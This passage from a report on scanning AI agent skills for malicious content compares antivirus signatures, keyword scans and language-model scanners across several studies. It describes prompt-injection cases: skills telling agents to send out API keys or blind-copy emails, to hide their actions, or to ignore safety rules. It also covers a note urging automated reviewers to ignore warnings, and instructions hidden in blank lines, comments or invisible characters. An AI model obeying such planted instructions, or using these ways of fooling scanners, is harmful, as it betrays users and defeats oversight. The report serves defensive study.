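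The wording was unusual and recurred, so it would have made a good signature. But antivirus makers have to choose which files to study, and a text file that targets AI agents may not have been a priority. When Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra wrote about this file, D in the exposure window was nearly two months and still growing.

### When the same words are harmless

Malware scanners can mistake security manuals for malware. One skill on skills.sh teaches agents to recognise fileless malware, which runs without saving a program to disk. An antivirus product flagged the skill's SKILL.md file as malware. According to Gen Agent Trust Hub's *detecting-fileless-malware-techniques* (2026), an audit from 7 April, this was a false positive because the file quotes malicious commands to show what they look like.

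The false alarm also shows that antivirus products search the text of skills. The product flagged text associated with attacks, but couldn't distinguish a quotation from an instruction.

Everyday phrases are even harder to use as signatures. VirusTotal found skills that told the agent to write to its memory files or not to mention its actions, but didn't say how many. Words like "silently" and references to memory files also appear in legitimate skills, and simple rules couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from legitimate ones.

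A company can reduce false alarms by making a signature longer. The word "silently" alone would match many innocent skills, while a whole sentence from api-helper, including its address, would match hardly anything except copies and articles that quote it. But a longer signature is easier to escape, by accident or on purpose, because changing any part of the sentence breaks the match. For ordinary language, there may be no signature length that avoids false alarms and still catches new wordings.

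The argument therefore holds for new injections but not for all injections. A malware database can recognise a known text or address, but it has no good way to recognise a new sentence that uses ordinary words and sends nothing to a known address.

### Injections that come with malicious code

A scanner that recognises a skill's malicious code also stops any prompt injection that comes with it. This approach looks promising because the Snyk team's detectors found malicious code in all 76 skills the team confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91% of them. If every injection came with malicious code, a good code scanner could catch them all.

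But these results come from Snyk's own detectors, which combine language models with fixed rules. An antivirus engine might have recognised far fewer. Koi examined the same registry that week and found harmful code inside the package in only three of 341 malicious skills.

Snyk's "malicious code" category also seems broad. Two of the 76 skills, both from the publisher pepe276, count towards the 100% even though they carried out "no malicious action per se", according to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. These skills added hidden characters to the agent's messages and tried to persuade it to ignore its safety rules.

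The 76 confirmed cases may leave out some attacks that consist only of instructions. The team's injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, or roughly 100, and about 35 of these aren't among the 76. The researchers say they didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so some of the 35 could be instruction-only attacks and others could be false alarms.

### Skills without malicious code

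VirusTotal's October analysis covers 35,878 skills that people had submitted to VirusTotal, including 6,637 malicious ones. In about 4,100 of the malicious skills (62%), VirusTotal found harmful instructions in the documentation but no malicious code. An engine that recognised all malicious code and nothing else would catch all 76 of Snyk's skills but only 38% of VirusTotal's 6,637.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. If a SKILL.md file tells the agent to download and run a program, Snyk may count it as malicious code and VirusTotal as a harmful instruction. The 4,100 skills could therefore include many with fake prerequisites like February's, which led to ordinary malware. VirusTotal's post doesn't separate these from skills like the malaria one, which involves no program.

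The dates also differ. Snyk's skills come from the first weeks of the problem, when a few publishers were uploading near-copies of the same attack.

VirusTotal's analysis can't be used to measure detection, because its own system decided which skills were malicious. Any injection the system missed would be among the 29,241 skills it didn't label malicious. The 18.5% it did label malicious also isn't an estimate for any registry, since people may be more likely to submit files they already suspect.

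Even so, thousands of skills whose malicious content is in their text are enough to rule out relying on code scanners alone.

### A keyword scanner tested on a million skills

The security company PromptArmor ran the largest test of a scanner on planted injections. It tested a security scan that Microsoft includes in Copilot Cowork, in a built-in skill for creating and checking other skills. The scan searches for fixed phrases and code patterns. It isn't a malware database, so the results don't measure VirusTotal or other services that keep records of known files.

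For *1 Million Malicious Skills*, PromptArmor collected 1,046,565 different skills from six marketplaces and planted an attack in each one. The attacks came from BIPIA, Microsoft's benchmark for prompt injection. The scan caught 10.7% of them, and 0.4% after PromptArmor altered them slightly.

The scan missed every BIPIA attack written in plain language, even without the alteration. PromptArmor attributes this to the scan looking for the stock phrases of older injections. The other BIPIA attacks are code, so the 10.7% of attacks it caught must all have been code. If half of the attacks were code, for example, the scan caught about 21% of those.

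The test used a million skills but only 250 different attacks, which PromptArmor turned into about 5,000 variants by changing details such as web addresses. Planting these in more skills adds little evidence, because a phrase that the scan doesn't look for will get through in every skill.

BIPIA's attacks are also meant for outside content that an agent reads, not for skills. One makes the agent add a line about a prince who needs help transferring money. A scanner that compared this instruction with the skill's purpose might easily catch it, so a keyword scanner's failure to catch the attacks doesn't mean they were subtle.

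PromptArmor tested only the fixed-pattern part of Microsoft's check. In the full procedure, an agent also interprets the results and tries out the skill, which might catch more. PromptArmor left this out because running a malicious skill could itself cause the harm. PromptArmor sells skill assessments, so it benefits if Microsoft's built-in scan looks inadequate.

Before PromptArmor planted the attack, the scan flagged 3.8% of the skills, and 12.9% of those from ClawHub. Nobody checked how many of these flags were justified, so the false-alarm rate is unclear. The 0.4% after the alteration is lower than the original 3.8%, so PromptArmor presumably counted only flags caused by the attack, although it doesn't explain this.

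### Signature rules tested on skills

*The Devil Wears Markdown*, from November 2026, tests scanners that are closer to antivirus signatures. The researchers collected 400 malicious and 300 harmless skills, used 560 to tune the scanners, and kept the other 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones for the test. The labels came from the original collections, and nobody had independently checked whether 200 of the skills labeled harmless were safe.

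The scanners included YARA, which searches files for patterns written by malware analysts, and OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a set of Microsoft rules for finding backdoors in open-source packages. The researchers also ran Cisco's skill-scanner, with and without its language model.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% | 5 points |
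| YARA | 91% | 82% | 9 points |
| Cisco, without a language model | 91% | 55% | 36 points |
| Cisco, with a language model | 85% | 67% | 18 points |
| The researchers' own system | 85% | 8% | 77 points |

A scanner that flagged skills at random would flag equal shares of malicious and benign skills, so the difference between those shares is more informative than the share of malicious skills caught. YARA caught 91% of the malicious skills largely because it flagged nearly every skill.

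The researchers also measured how often a malicious skill gets more alerts than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. In the tuning set, this happened 47% of the time for YARA and 49% for OSS-Detect-Backdoor. In the test set, harmless skills set off an average of 106 YARA alerts and malicious ones 60. A few harmless skills with hundreds of alerts raised the harmless average, and the medians for the two groups were almost identical.

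The rules fail partly because they were written to find harmful patterns in files generally, and a skill contains many commands, addresses and references to passwords for legitimate reasons. VirusTotal's engines use their own private signatures. VirusTotal flagged under 8% of ClawHub, which suggests that these signatures are far more selective.

The language model seems to have made Cisco's scanner worse, but the researchers scored the two settings differently. They counted any alert as a detection when the language model was off, and used the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict when it was on. They also used a small model, Qwen3:8B. With other models and skills, Yang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of only 17% to 18% for the same scanner.

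The test set includes both attacks in code and attacks in instructions, but the table doesn't report results for attacks in instructions separately. A scanner could therefore score well in the table while missing every attack written only in prose.

### Tests on instructions alone

*MalSkillBench* (2026) is a better starting point for a separate test because it labels its 3,944 malicious skills by whether they attack through code, prompt injection or both. It concludes that a scanner has to consider a skill's task, code and instructions together.

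*SkillSecurer* reports results for a category it calls prompt hijacking, which includes the falsified backup check. There are 20 cases, and the paper gives two sets of results:

| Scanner | Caught, first set | Caught, second set |
|---|---:|---:|
| SkillSecurer | 17 | 20 |
| Skill Scanner | 11 | 19 |
| SkillSpector | 13 | 20 |
| AI-Infra | 8–13 | 6–18 |

These scanners can detect harmful instructions in plain language, and in the second set two of the three outside scanners missed at most one case. But the same scanner could miss nearly half the cases in one set and almost none in the other, so no single percentage summarizes the results fairly. SkillSecurer's own score deserves less weight because the same project generated the attacks. AI-Infra's results vary widely even within a set.

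None of these scanners is a malware database. The closest thing to a test of VirusTotal comes from Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*. They compared several scanners on 78 skills from ClawHub that they describe as confirmed malicious and 22 harmless ones. Nineteen of the 78 were in a prompt-injection category:

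| Method | Caught, of 19 | Harmless skills flagged, of 22 |
|---|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 2 |
| ClawScan | 3 | 1 |
| Language model, simple prompt | 12 | 3 |
| Language model, prompt with examples | 13 | 2 |
| The researchers' own system | 19 | 0 |

VirusTotal did better where the problem was in code, flagging nine of the 27 skills in the command injection category. Across all categories, it flagged 15 of the 78 skills.

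Even a scanner that catches up to about 15% of such skills could detect zero out of 19 by chance. The definition of the category is a bigger problem, because it covers skills that treat outside content as instructions to the agent. That includes a badly designed skill that an attacker could exploit, even if its author meant no harm. An antivirus company has little reason to flag such a skill as malware. The researchers' own system rated all 19 as suspicious and none as malicious.

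The paper also doesn't distinguish between VirusTotal's engines and Code Insight. It calls VirusTotal signature-based, and in one case it names two antivirus products whose detections contributed to the verdict. This suggests the researchers were looking at engine results, but Code Insight may also have played a part in the 19 cases.

### What is known about VirusTotal's engines

No published study appears to have tested VirusTotal's antivirus engines by themselves on skills whose only payload is plain-language instructions. The widespread claim that the engines miss such skills is based on the argument about signatures, the 19 skills in Hossain and colleagues' study, and individual cases.

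The individual cases mostly support the claim. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, who work at VirusTotal and Google, write that signature-based scanners often detect nothing in malicious instruction files. The file that stole API keys is one of their examples. They chose these examples to present Code Insight, which had spotted what those scanners missed, so the cases aren't a representative sample.

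In a partial exception that the article also describes, a few antivirus companies flagged a skill that instructed an agent to steal passwords and gain higher privileges on Windows. The engines can therefore detect some harmful instruction files. A file about attacking Windows probably contains technical terms that a signature can match, unlike a request to misreport malaria figures.

VirusTotal could answer most of the question with data it already has. For each of the roughly 4,100 malicious skills without malicious code, it could publish how many engines flagged the skill on the first day and a month later. It would have to separate skills that lead to a program from those that don't. This would still leave out injections that VirusTotal's own analysis missed, so a fair test would need some skills that people had labelled independently. It would also need harmless skills with similar wording.

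### What language models add

A language model can compare an instruction with the skill's purpose, which a signature can't do. VirusTotal found a sales email skill that instructed the agent to send a blind copy of every message to an outside address, along with the user's research file. Sending email and using the research file are both part of the skill's task, so the only problem is that the user never asked for a stranger to get copies. A model can detect that without having seen the address or the wording before.

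In Hossain and colleagues' test, a language model with a simple prompt caught 12 of the 19 skills that VirusTotal missed, and the prompt with examples caught one more. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, a much more elaborate system that read only each skill's contents caught 68% of all malicious skills but raised the 21 false alarms mentioned earlier.

Running the skill helped that system considerably, and the method is particularly promising for detecting harmful instructions. In the sandbox, an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, tried to use the skill while refusing anything dangerous and recording what it refused, so an instruction to send private files away would leave evidence even if the skill contained no program. The system counted a refusal as strong evidence only if it could trace the dangerous instruction to the skill's own files, because the agent might have hallucinated the danger.

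The language-model stage of the full system averaged 156 seconds per skill on a cluster of eight graphics processors. At that rate, analysing ClawHub's 68,096 listings one at a time would take about 120 days, not counting the sandbox runs. ClawHub grew by about 130 skills a day between late June and mid-July. Analysing a day's new skills would take under six hours, though updates to existing skills would add to the work.

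### How a skill's text can mislead the model

A language-model scanner has to read text that the attacker wrote. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the skill format doesn't separate instructions from data, so detection is difficult "for a reason that admits no incremental fix". The agent faces this problem when it uses a skill, and the scanner faces a similar one. The scanner should treat the whole skill as evidence, but parts of it may be written as orders or reassurances to the scanner.

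Some attackers address the scanner directly. VirusTotal describes a skill called agent-hardening, which was presented as a check for hidden text in an agent's memory but contained hidden text telling the agent to add a slogan to every answer. It ended with a note to automated reviewers, in which the attacker declared that the skill had passed an audit and asked them to ignore any warnings. VirusTotal classified the skill as malicious anyway. Scanners should treat such a note as a warning sign, because honest authors rarely need to tell a scanner what to conclude.

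Harmful instructions are harder for scanners to catch when they come with a plausible explanation than when they are stated openly. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it got malicious skills past every skill scanner it tested, including those on ClawHub and skills.sh. The company argues that scanners often have to accept a skill's explanation of its behavior, because legitimate skills sometimes do strange things for good reasons.

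One of its examples is a legitimate script in Anthropic's official skills for Office files. The script makes another program load extra code, which would normally be a strong warning sign, but its author describes this as a workaround for restricted environments. The language model in Cisco's scanner rated the issue as low severity, partly on the basis of that explanation. The rating was reasonable for this skill, but a dishonest author can also write a convincing explanation.

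The scanner often can't check the explanation a skill gives for an instruction. Suppose a skill called meeting-notes tells the agent to send each summary to an address it describes as "the company archive". This is helpful if the address belongs to the user's employer, but otherwise it is theft. The registry scans the skill once for all users, without knowing where they work. Flagging every such address would also flag honest skills.

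Language models also make mistakes without an attacker's help. *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a harmless research skill whose setup instructions included a command to download and run an installer from the vendor's site. The system's final verdict was that the skill was malware. Its report labeled the command a normal setup step in one finding, with 100% confidence, and remote code execution in another, with 92% confidence.

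The choice of model can matter more than the design of the scanner. Hossain and colleagues ran their system with four language models on the same skills, and the share it found vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. If these were the 100 skills from their main test, the system must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones when it used the model with the 95% rate, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of no false alarms. A registry that reports using "AI scanning" therefore tells its users very little unless it also names the model and publishes its error rates.

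Most of these tests also use attacks that nobody had adapted to the scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* acknowledges this and presents its results as performance on a fixed collection. Detection rates would probably be lower against attackers who adapt to the scanner, and the Trail of Bits result is consistent with that.

### Instructions hidden from human reviewers

Some attackers try harder to hide instructions from people than from scanners. In 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills in VirusTotal's analysis (1.4%), the harmful instruction was where a reviewer was unlikely to see it. It followed a long run of blank lines in 56 skills, was inside a comment that web pages don't display in 28, and was written in invisible characters in six. An agent reads the file itself, so it receives the hidden text too. VirusTotal describes the counts as lower bounds.

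Hiding an instruction can make it easier for a scanner to find. A fixed rule can easily detect 700 blank lines in a row, which hardly any honest author would need, even though it can't recognise every way of asking for a password. Many invisible characters are also suspicious, although some languages use a few of them legitimately. Instructions hidden in ordinary comments are harder to detect because honest authors use comments all the time, so a scanner has to judge their meaning.

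VirusTotal recommends removing or decoding invisible characters and shortening long runs of blank lines before any scanner reads the text. This takes little effort. It lets fixed rules match words that invisible characters had broken up, and it makes a language model with a length limit less likely to stop before the end of the file. Human reviewers should read the raw file and check its last lines.

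Reviewers should also read a skill's header, which agents load at startup. An instruction there can affect the agent even if the user never asks for that skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* warns that reviewers who study the body and skim the header are neglecting the more important part.

The other 98.6% of the malicious skills didn't use these hiding methods, and in most of them a person who opened the files could have seen the harmful instruction or code. Recognising it as harmful is harder, because attackers often write it to look like a routine step. Someone reading the sales-email skill might well assume the extra address was part of an ordinary record-keeping system.
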